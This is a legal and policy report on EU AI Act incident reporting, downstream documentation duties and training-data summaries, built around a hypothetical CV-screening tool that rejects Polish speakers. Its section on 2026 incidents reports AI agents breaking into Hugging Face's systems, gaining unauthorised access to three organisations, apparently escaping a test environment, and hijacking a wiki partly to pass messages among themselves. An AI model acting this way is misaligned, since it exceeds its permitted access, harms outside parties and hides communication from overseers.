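The Commission published draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* explains that a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy can count as an incident or malfunction. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft lists discriminatory recruitment AI as an example, but treats breaches of fundamental rights as reportable only if they are significant and large-scale.

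The Act itself sets no such threshold. It requires harm to health or property to be serious, but does not require this of breaches of fundamental rights. A company that relied on the draft to ignore a few unlawful rejections would therefore be taking a risk.

### From the deployer to a national authority

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to monitor the tool according to its instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on the market) without undue delay. This rule is particularly useful for suspected discrimination because the employer does not first have to establish that the tool has broken equality law.

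If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software company, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If the employer cannot reach the software company, it must follow the reporting rules for providers itself.

Those rules are in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The software company must report the incident to the authority in the member state where it occurred as soon as the company establishes a causal link with the tool, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the software company or, where applicable, the employer becomes aware of the incident. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but before informing the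 authority it must not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the causes.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect them. For AI-based medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules for injuries.

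Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a company that develops both the model and the screening tool instead reports to the AI Office, which passes the information on to the authority in the company's member state.

The first route does not yet apply to recruitment tools, because the deployer's duties begin with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. Article 73 is in a different chapter and was originally due to start in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably cannot apply to a screening tool before the high-risk rules do. Member states also had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, as Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports from a European Parliament briefing.

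### From the model provider to the AI Office

The second route is already open. Article 55(1)(c) (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

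The provider must report serious incidents whether or not its Model Report treats discrimination as a systemic risk. Article 55 refers to serious incidents in general, and Commitment 9 of the Code sets a deadline for reporting breaches of fundamental-rights law.

Under Commitment 9, signatories must make it easier for downstream providers, companies that modify the model, users and other third parties to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. An employer that uses a downstream provider's software can therefore report an incident directly to the signatory, even if the downstream provider does nothing. The Code does not specify what the reporting channel should look like. Signatories must also look for incidents in other sources, such as media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

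A signatory's initial report must cover, as far as the signatory knows:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the signatory has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs. They also describe any related patterns the signatory found through monitoring, such as near misses. The deadlines for the initial report resemble those in Article 73.

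| Type of incident | Model provider under the Code | System provider under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days |

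A widespread infringement is essentially conduct that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms people in several member states. A company that sells a discriminatory tool across the EU may therefore have two days to report instead of 15.

The Code's deadlines, which allow for exceptional circumstances, start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If nobody tells the AI company about the screening tool, its 15-day reporting deadline may never start. After reporting, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

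The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to hesitate.

### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also monitor their models after release to find out whether systemic risks might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must consider the monitoring methods listed in the Code but need not use all of them. These include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, dialogue with affected groups, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

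An AI company that offers its own chatbot must monitor its model there, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to monitor the model inside other companies' products. Its API logs alone would reveal little about discrimination in hiring, because they may show how the model scored a CV but not whether the employer rejected the applicant. The employer has that information, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to keep the hiring tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

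### A screening tool that rejects more Polish speakers

Suppose a German logistics company starts using a CV-screening tool in January 2028. The tool accepts CVs in German and Polish for warehouse jobs that require neither language. At first, it rejects about half of the applicants in each language. On 1 February, the AI company updates the model behind the tool. On 1 March, the logistics company reviews the results since the update and finds that the tool rejected 200 of 400 applicants who wrote in German but 272 of 400 who wrote in Polish. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

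The EU's equality directives do not list language as a protected characteristic, but rejecting Polish speakers more often can be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin unless the employer can justify it, which would be difficult for these jobs. Even if the employer is unsure about the law, it has reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so it must stop using the tool and inform the software company and the authority.

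The table shows what happens if the employer concludes that this is a serious incident, assuming that the AI company has signed the relevant chapters of the Code and that the 15-day limit applies.

| Who tells whom | Systemic-risk model | Model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Employer to software company | Immediately, by 2 March under the draft guidance | Same |
| Employer to German authority | Immediately after informing the software company | Same |
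| Software company to German authority | Immediately once a link is reasonably likely, by 16 March at the latest | Same |
| German authority to Commission | Immediately | Same |
| Software company to AI company | No express duty, but the AI company must make reporting easy | No express duty |
| AI company to AI Office | Within 15 days of learning that its model was involved | No duty to report incidents |

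The 16 March deadline runs from the employer's discovery of the incident, which is the safer reading of Article 73. If the software company informs the AI company on 10 March, the AI company's initial report is due by 25 March and its first update by 22 April. If the AI company resolves the incident on 1 May, its final report is due by 30 June. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report without undue delay but has no fixed number of days.

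The report can fail at the first step, when the employer has to notice the change. With only 20 Polish CVs, the margin of error would be about 21 points, larger than the difference itself, so the employer could not tell whether the tool had changed. The software company could combine figures from many small employers, but only if they share them. An employer that doesn't know about the update also has no particular reason to check in February.

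The next weak point is the software company, which may change its prompt, see the rejection rates converge and consider the matter closed. If it reported to the authority and investigated properly, it has met its duties, but the AI company may never hear of the problem. Other hiring tools built on the same model could go on rejecting Polish speakers.

Even if the model provider hears of the breach, it may blame the tool's prompt. A provider that has signed the Code must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the breach, directly or indirectly, so it can't wait for proof. The best evidence would be a regression test comparing the old and new model versions, but Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't stop the provider from retiring the old one.

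If the model is below the threshold, the AI company can ignore the software company's message without breaching the incident rules. If the German authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) still allows it to ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission also knows about the incident from the authority's notification, but it has no deadline for raising it with the AI company.

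### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 tested the second route, though they did not start with a deployer. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test.

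Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, criticised how the EU had found out about the incident. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," he said, according to the technology news site TNW. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). This weakens Benifei's criticism only if OpenAI told the Office before it told the public.

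Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

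Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test environment. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports a broad duty for signatories, though a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The exemption would not apply to the AI company in the hiring example, because its model is on the market.

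A second case shows that reporting can depend on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. He said such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

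The Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before companies have to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, so discrimination is harder to detect than a cyberattack, whose traces the attacked company can find. The employer and the software company therefore have to repeat their comparisons between groups after every update.

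### Whether other companies learn of the incident

If the software company, as provider, has reason to think its high-risk system no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, so other employers that use the same screening tool should hear about the problem.

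No equivalent rule protects companies that have built different tools on the same model. The AI company sends its incident reports to authorities, which must keep them confidential, and Commitment 9 does not require it to produce a version for customers. If a weakness in how the model handles Polish is confirmed, the AI company should add it to its documentation for downstream providers, but companies that already use the model may not check for revisions.

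Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar difficulty with AI agents, and argue that disclosure duties for providers do not adequately address responsibility split among many parties. In the hiring example, only the AI company knows all its direct customers, and it could warn them in one message without naming the employer or the applicants. Until a rule requires such warnings, a software company can ask the AI company after each update whether it has learned of any new limitations.

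## What providers have published so far

OpenAI, Google and Mistral have all signed the Transparency chapter, but the software company has to get documentation from each in a different way. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data and asks customers to request its other model documentation, according to its help page *EU AI Act*. The request form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, also takes copyright complaints. On Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, visitors select whether they are writing on behalf of the AI Office, a national authority or a downstream provider. An employer that only uses a finished screening tool fits none of these categories. Mistral lets anyone download the latest documentation for its Large 3 model.

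A contact page satisfies the duty to publish contact details, but under the Code's form, providers should also supply the downstream items without waiting for a request. OpenAI and Google may do so for existing customers by email or behind a login, where outsiders can't see it. Mistral's approach is better for companies still choosing a model, because they can read the documentation the same day. This approach also makes it harder for competitors to argue that such items are too secret to publish.

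Mistral's description of its data is very general, however. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary by a European think tank, quotes it in full. Mistral states that it trained, tested and validated Large 3 on "a diverse text and image dataset" in multiple languages, drawn from the public internet, licensed collections, synthetic data and the use of its own products. The description names no language, so it does not help anyone judge how well the model reads Polish.

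The model card on Hugging Face is more useful. Mistral recommends roughly square images and warns against very thin or wide ones. An A4 page is 1.4 times as tall as it is wide, so the software company has reason to test whether the model reads scanned CVs better when the tool adds side margins to make each page square. Mistral also acknowledges that Large 3 can perform worse than models optimised for vision. The Code's form has no field for limitations like these.

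Such information can get lost when another company distributes the model. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists the training and test data as "Undisclosed" and refers readers to the model card for benchmark results. A company that relied on the catalogue could wrongly conclude that Mistral had published nothing about its data.

A version's release date can also be a poor guide to when its documentation is due. Mistral groups Medium 3.0, released in May 2025, with version 3.5, released in April 2026. If the two legally count as one model, that model was on the market before August 2025, and the documentation for both versions may not be due until August 2027.

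### OpenAI's account of its own compliance

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules, describes how the company's practices fit the Code. Most of it concerns safety and security. OpenAI says it tests its models extensively before release, brings in outside testers and publishes system cards with major releases. Its Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, sets out how it evaluates and manages serious risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how these practices align with legal requirements, including the Code.

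OpenAI covers customers in one paragraph, which lists model documentation, system cards, safety information, usage policies and guidance on identifying AI-generated content. It does not go through the Transparency chapter measure by measure or mention the 14-day limit for answering requests. On its help page, OpenAI says only that it will acknowledge and review what customers submit. The software company therefore learns where to ask, but not how soon OpenAI will answer or whether it will share results for a particular language or group.

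### The first five training-data summaries

The summary of training content has to be public, so outsiders can check whether a provider has published one. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for these summaries with search engines and AI search tools, and in model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. They first checked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They then turned to the European Open Source AI Index, a database of open models. By mid-January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply to new models, they had found four summaries. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

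The researchers turned the official template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. A summary gets 1, 0.5 or 0 for each check that applies to the model, multiplied by a weight for importance. Checks of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Checks of accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which reflects whether people such as copyright holders can act on the information. One researcher scored each summary and another verified the scores, so there was no second, independent set of scores for comparison.

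| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The transparency scores are one to six points lower than the plain average of section scores that the paper describes as its method. The five models rank in the same order either way, so the discrepancy matters little.

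Microsoft scored low because it left out the section on user data and answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Phi-4 dates from 2024, so its summary is not due until August 2027.

A high score does not necessarily mean that a summary is informative. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, and the template asks relatively little about such data. Bielik's summary lost points partly because SpeakLeash referred readers to other documents for details of its public datasets. It may still be the most informative of the five for a company that screens Polish CVs, because SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that the data focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

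### Summaries from the large providers

Most large providers published their summaries only when enforcement was close. In December 2025, Open Future suspected that they were deliberately delaying. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

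Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office's powers began, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. By September, OpenAI had a summary for GPT-6 Astra ready one day before the model's release. This timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get providers to publish than the duty alone.

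The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to count and grade the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that the average grades were mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the most relevant domain names. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. The lab also had trouble finding many of the summaries. OpenAI's, for example, were on a general help page instead of with its model documentation.

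AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* currently contains 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Fifteen of the 64 received at least a B for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness. No summary from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI received a B on either measure. Each of the three summaries from Meta, which declined to sign the Code, received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Seven of the eight from Anthropic, which signed the Code, received the same grades.

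The lab also lists 46 models that appear to lack a required summary. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of these models may be covered by the summary of the model they are based on. A low grade doesn't prove a breach, because providers also get credit for filling in optional fields.

The law has nevertheless made some companies disclose more than before. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data and quoted the company as saying that it does not communicate on its training datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a score of 1 for disclosing how it notifies users that it trains models on their data. That score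 does not measure whether users notice the notification.

Mistral (2026) now states in its summary for Ministral 3 3B, a small model, that the training text came from public datasets, user data, synthetic data and material curated by other companies. The AI Accountability Lab still gave the summary a C on both measures because it lacks a list of crawled domains and a full list of large public datasets.

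### What the summaries reveal about quality and equity

According to recital 107 of the Act, the public summaries of training content are meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. Legislators did not design them for companies that build on models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The template covers the model's identity, the sources of its data, and how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It has no field for test results or measures against bias.

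The summaries can still help the software company because they cover some points that the Code's form omits or reserves for the authorities. The table shows what the company could learn from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | What OpenAI discloses | What the maker of a CV-screening tool can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | Some data collected as late as 6 August 2026 | The model may know recent job titles, but the share of recent data is unknown |
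| Languages | Strong English coverage and "substantial representation across EU official languages" | The data probably include Polish, in an unknown amount |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Only a minimum for estimating the training computation |
| Web sources | Common Crawl by name, otherwise types of website | Too little to check for unsuitable sources |
| Synthetic data | Generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models | Errors and biases of older models may have carried over |
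| Later versions | The same description applies to later releases in the model's lifecycle | No way to tell what data an update added |

The summary also covers, at least in part, seven of the form's 20 downstream items: the provider's name, the model's name, its EU release date, the models it builds on, and the type, provenance and curation of its data. The company can read these without filling in OpenAI's request form.

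These facts are of little use for judging quality. Mistral, for Ministral 3 3B, and OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra, both ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens, so the reported amount of text hardly helps to tell a small model from a leading one. Both companies also describe their data as varied and multilingual, which is true of most large language models.

The description of languages is the part of the summary most relevant to equity, but it does not replace test results by language. The summary also does not show whether the model treats men and women alike. The software company can cite OpenAI's phrase about EU languages when it asks under Measure 1.2 how much of the text was Polish.

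### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Many smaller developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, where outsiders can search the documentation. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the public repositories created there up to 2 September 2026, one month after enforcement began. They searched the repositories' cards, discussions and change logs for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two coders independently sorted the matches and agreed on 96% of them. They discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English, including many matches for "aia", which is also the language code for Arosi.

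Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.03%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 94% of those contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually no longer than a paragraph. Some owners said their model complied, while others said users were responsible for complying. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus more on who is responsible than on how anyone complies.

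In nine cards, the owners claimed that the Act or parts of it did not apply. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, treating the Commission's indicative criterion as if it were a threshold in the Act.

The 0.03% figure doesn't measure compliance, because more than half of the cards describe datasets or applications instead of models, and many of the models are probably either too specialised to count as general-purpose or covered by the open-source exemption. A card can also contain everything in Annex XII without mentioning the Act, and a company may keep its documentation elsewhere. The content of the statements is better evidence, because a downstream company can't check a bare claim of compliance.

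Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite a study of 11,682 cards for popular datasets, which found that only 6.81% of the cards had a section on bias and limitations. A software company that wants to fine-tune a model on public data will therefore usually have to check the data for bias itself.

In the discussions, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion wrote that it had deprecated versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. Such deprecations are another reason for a company to keep its own copy of an open model's weights.

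### How a survey could measure compliance

None of these counts covers documents that providers supply in confidence. The public evidence would look the same whether OpenAI had sent complete documentation to every company that asked or ignored half of the requests. Missing public information therefore does not prove a breach of the duty to inform downstream providers. A missing training-data summary is stronger evidence of a breach because the Act requires providers to publish one, although the lab may have overlooked a published summary or misjudged whether the model needs one.

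A survey of downstream providers could show what they receive. It should randomly sample companies that build on models from different providers, including small companies and those that have never requested anything, because surveying only companies that had complained would exaggerate the problem. For a specific model, each company would report which of the 20 items it received without asking, when it sent any further request, when the answer came, and whether the answer covered known limitations or results by language and group. Respondents should check their files, because few will remember whether a reply took 12 days or 20. They could also report whether each field contained a usable answer, without revealing confidential details.

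With 400 companies, the overall results would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If only 50 of them used a particular provider's models, the margin for that provider would be about 14 points, so comparing providers fairly would require a larger sample.

Several software companies could make the answers easier to compare by asking each of their model providers the same test question, such as how accurately the model extracts dates from Polish documents, and recording whether a useful answer arrives within 14 days. They should send the requests from their ordinary accounts and on different days, since a provider that recognised the test might answer faster than usual. This would measure how quickly and fully providers reply, but not whether their replies are true, which the AI Office could check by comparing them with the evaluation results in each provider's technical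 documentation.

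## What a downstream company can do when information is missing

When the AI company has not supplied a fact that the software company needs, the easiest remedy is a well-argued request. Negotiating a contract takes longer, and complaining to the AI Office can strain a relationship the software company depends on. None of these guarantees an answer, so the software company also has to decide whether it can build its tool without that fact.

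### A request tied to a legal duty

A request that names the product, the missing fact and the legal duty behind the question is much harder for a provider to refuse than one for "more information about bias", which is easy to put off. The table gives examples for the CV-screening tool.

| Question to the AI company | Duty the software company can cite | How it would use the answer |
|---|---|---|
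| How much less accurately does the model read Polish documents than English ones? | Article 10, on examining bias | To decide how many Polish CVs to test |
| Which page layouts often cause errors? | Article 13, on telling deployers about foreseeable risks | To warn employers in the instructions for use |
| How long will the current version stay available? | Article 15, on consistent accuracy throughout the lifecycle | To schedule regression tests |
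| Why do the terms restrict ranking people? | Article 9, on known and foreseeable risks | To decide whether the model should score applicants at all |

These duties do not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so the software company should also cite its existing right under Article 53 to a good understanding of the model. If the AI company has signed the Transparency chapter, the software company should also mention Measure 1.2 and its 14-day limit in the request.

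For each question, the software company should ask whether the AI company has no result or is withholding one. If no result exists, writing again is pointless and the software company has to run the test itself. If the AI company is withholding a result, the two companies can discuss how to protect it. A written refusal is also useful evidence for a later complaint.

A confidentiality agreement may be enough if the AI company fears that its customer will pass secrets on. If it fears that the customer will use them itself, for instance because the customer also develops models, the two can agree on narrower access. For example, the AI company could let an independent tester examine the full results and confirm only that accuracy on Polish documents exceeds an agreed level.

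Any such agreement should allow the software company to use the results in its instructions for use and to show them to authorities. Otherwise, the company might learn that the model misreads Polish CVs but have no right to warn the employer.

### What Article 25 requires

Two paragraphs of Article 25 cover information sharing, and they bind different companies. Paragraph 2 binds the original provider of an AI system when someone else turns it into a high-risk system, for example when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. It does not help the software company, because that company builds a new system on a model instead of repurposing a finished system.

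Paragraph 4 does cover the CV-screening tool. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act.

A model provider counts as a supplier under this paragraph because the 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of things supplied. The original wording already suggested this, since it exempted free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would have been pointless if the paragraph did not cover models.

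Article 25(4) obliges the model provider and the system's provider to agree on what is necessary, but it doesn't list documents that the system's provider can demand or set a procedure for settling disagreements. Khan and Saeed therefore go somewhat too far when they read Article 25 as obliging the model provider to supply whatever the system's provider needs for its own data and documentation duties. They also warn that the system's provider may have no contractual leverage, and they recommend making the Annex XII documentation an explicit condition of supply.

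The paragraph also takes effect too late for many contracts. If the software company signs a three-year contract in early 2027, the duty to have a written agreement will begin during the first year. The company should therefore negotiate the terms it needs before it signs.

### Model terms and procurement clauses

Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. According to Punzi and colleagues, it had not published any as of November 2026. Model providers will be free to reject the terms, but a small company could still use them as a neutral starting point, and a provider would find it harder to dismiss the AI Office's wording than a customer's own draft.

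For now, the nearest official template is a set of EU model clauses for buying AI. The Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI drafted them with the Commission's support. A public body can add the clauses to its contract for an AI system to commit the supplier to obligations on matters such as risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The main contract still covers ordinary commercial matters such as payment and liability.

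Punzi and colleagues see the clauses as an emerging framework that could make negotiations between model providers and downstream companies less one-sided. The clauses can do this only indirectly, because they are meant for public bodies that buy finished systems. If a city council uses them to buy the CV-screening tool, the software company owes the council information, but the AI company is not a party to the contract. The software company should therefore get matching promises from the AI company before it bids. Otherwise, it may promise the council information it cannot obtain.

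The clauses can still put some pressure on model providers. If several councils ask for results by language, the software company can show the AI company which sales they will both lose without them. Private companies can also adapt sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law, a professional association, to help allocate responsibilities under the Act between the parties.

Whichever template it uses, the software company should concentrate on promises that its own tests cannot replace. The most important are prompt warning of newly discovered limitations, and enough notice and overlap between versions to run regression tests. The contract should also specify what happens if the AI company breaks a promise. A right to leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees is usually more useful than a claim for damages, because the software company would struggle to prove how much money it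 lost because of a missing test result.

### Why a small company may not get better terms

Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers have technical knowledge, computing and evaluation resources, and bargaining power that downstream companies typically lack. Part of the problem is the cost of negotiating. Suppose a provider spends 40 hours, at €150 an hour, answering one customer's questions and agreeing on special terms. That €6,000 is 15% of the annual revenue from a customer that pays €40,000, but only 0.15% for one that pays €4 million, so even a well-meaning provider will offer the small customer its standard terms.

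Providers also have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests. A guarantee that the model will rank applicants fairly would make the provider responsible for prompts it did not write. Separate notice periods for thousands of customers could force it to keep many old versions running. An open-ended right to inspect its evaluations would put any trade secrets at risk.

These reasons are much weaker when the AI company already has a figure that describes a limitation relevant to the customer. Sending it takes little effort and doesn't commit the company to any guarantee about the finished tool. The right to information under Article 53 doesn't depend on how much a customer spends, so the software company should not have to buy a more expensive plan to get the Annex XII items.

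A small company has a better chance of getting an answer if it asks questions that many other customers share. If one answer serves 500 companies, the €6,000 comes to €12 per company, and the AI company has a good reason to publish the answer. A trade association can collect such questions and send them for its members, which also avoids singling out any one company. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Association of the Luxembourg Fund Industry is among the financial organisations that have pointed to the value of standard clauses.

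A downstream company also has more bargaining power before it chooses a model. While it is still comparing two models, it can tell both providers that it will choose the one that answers. After launch, the provider knows that switching would require the company to adapt its prompts and repeat its tests.

### A complaint to the AI Office

If the AI company still refuses, the software company can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission published a channel for such complaints on 31 July 2026. The complainant fills in and signs a template in any official EU language and sends it by email. The complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give its reasons for complaining, and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement.

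Under *Article 89*, a complaint can also include information that the company gathered itself. The software company could attach its request, the refusal, and a test in which the model misread dates in Polish documents. The test would help show that the documentation omits a limitation, but not that the AI company knew about it.

The complaint channel covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A signatory that answers after 20 days instead of 14 has departed from a voluntary code, but that alone does not prove a breach of the Act. The complaint should therefore explain why the missing answer leaves the software company without a good understanding of the model. If the AI company refuses to make an agreement under Article 25(4), the software company would have to complain to a national market surveillance authority instead. For a model that was on the market before August 2025, a complaint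 about missing documentation will usually be premature until August 2027.

Complaining also carries a commercial risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that complainants must give their names, that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused provider can see the file to defend itself. The Commission promises confidential treatment, but the software company should assume that the AI company will read what it writes. If the AI company sells its own recruitment product, a detailed account of the screening tool's failures would help it compete.

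The Commission also has an anonymous whistleblower tool for individuals with a professional connection to certain AI companies. An engineer at the AI company who knows that the company is hiding test results could use the tool, but the software company may not be able to use it to complain anonymously.

The Commission gives each complaint a reference number and examines the information. It tells the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. On its complaints page, the Commission sets no deadline for a decision and does not promise to obtain the missing documents, so a company that plans to launch its tool in three months cannot rely on a complaint. Complaints are more useful against a persistent problem, because the AI Office can recognise a pattern if ten companies report the same missing item.

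### What the AI Office can do with a complaint

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for the most advanced models, and its formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient. The table shows how those powers could affect the software company.

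| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it could mean for the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documentation and other information | A check on what the AI company supplied, but no right to see the answers |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Independent results, but no right to see them |
| Article 93 | Require the provider to comply with Article 53, mitigate systemic risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Possibly the missing information, but in an extreme case the loss of the model |
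| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Pressure on the AI company, but no compensation |

Article 91(1), as reproduced by Better Regulation, covers all documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. The AI Office can therefore compare what the AI company sends its customers with what it keeps on file for the authorities. If the file contains a poor result for Polish that the customers' version omits, the AI Office has good reason to ask why.

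According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. A provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined under Article 101. An ordinary customer cannot impose a similar penalty unless its contract provides for one.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets providers define what is relevant. Her examples concern safety decisions at the largest AI companies, but the argument applies at least as well to a documentation form with open text boxes.

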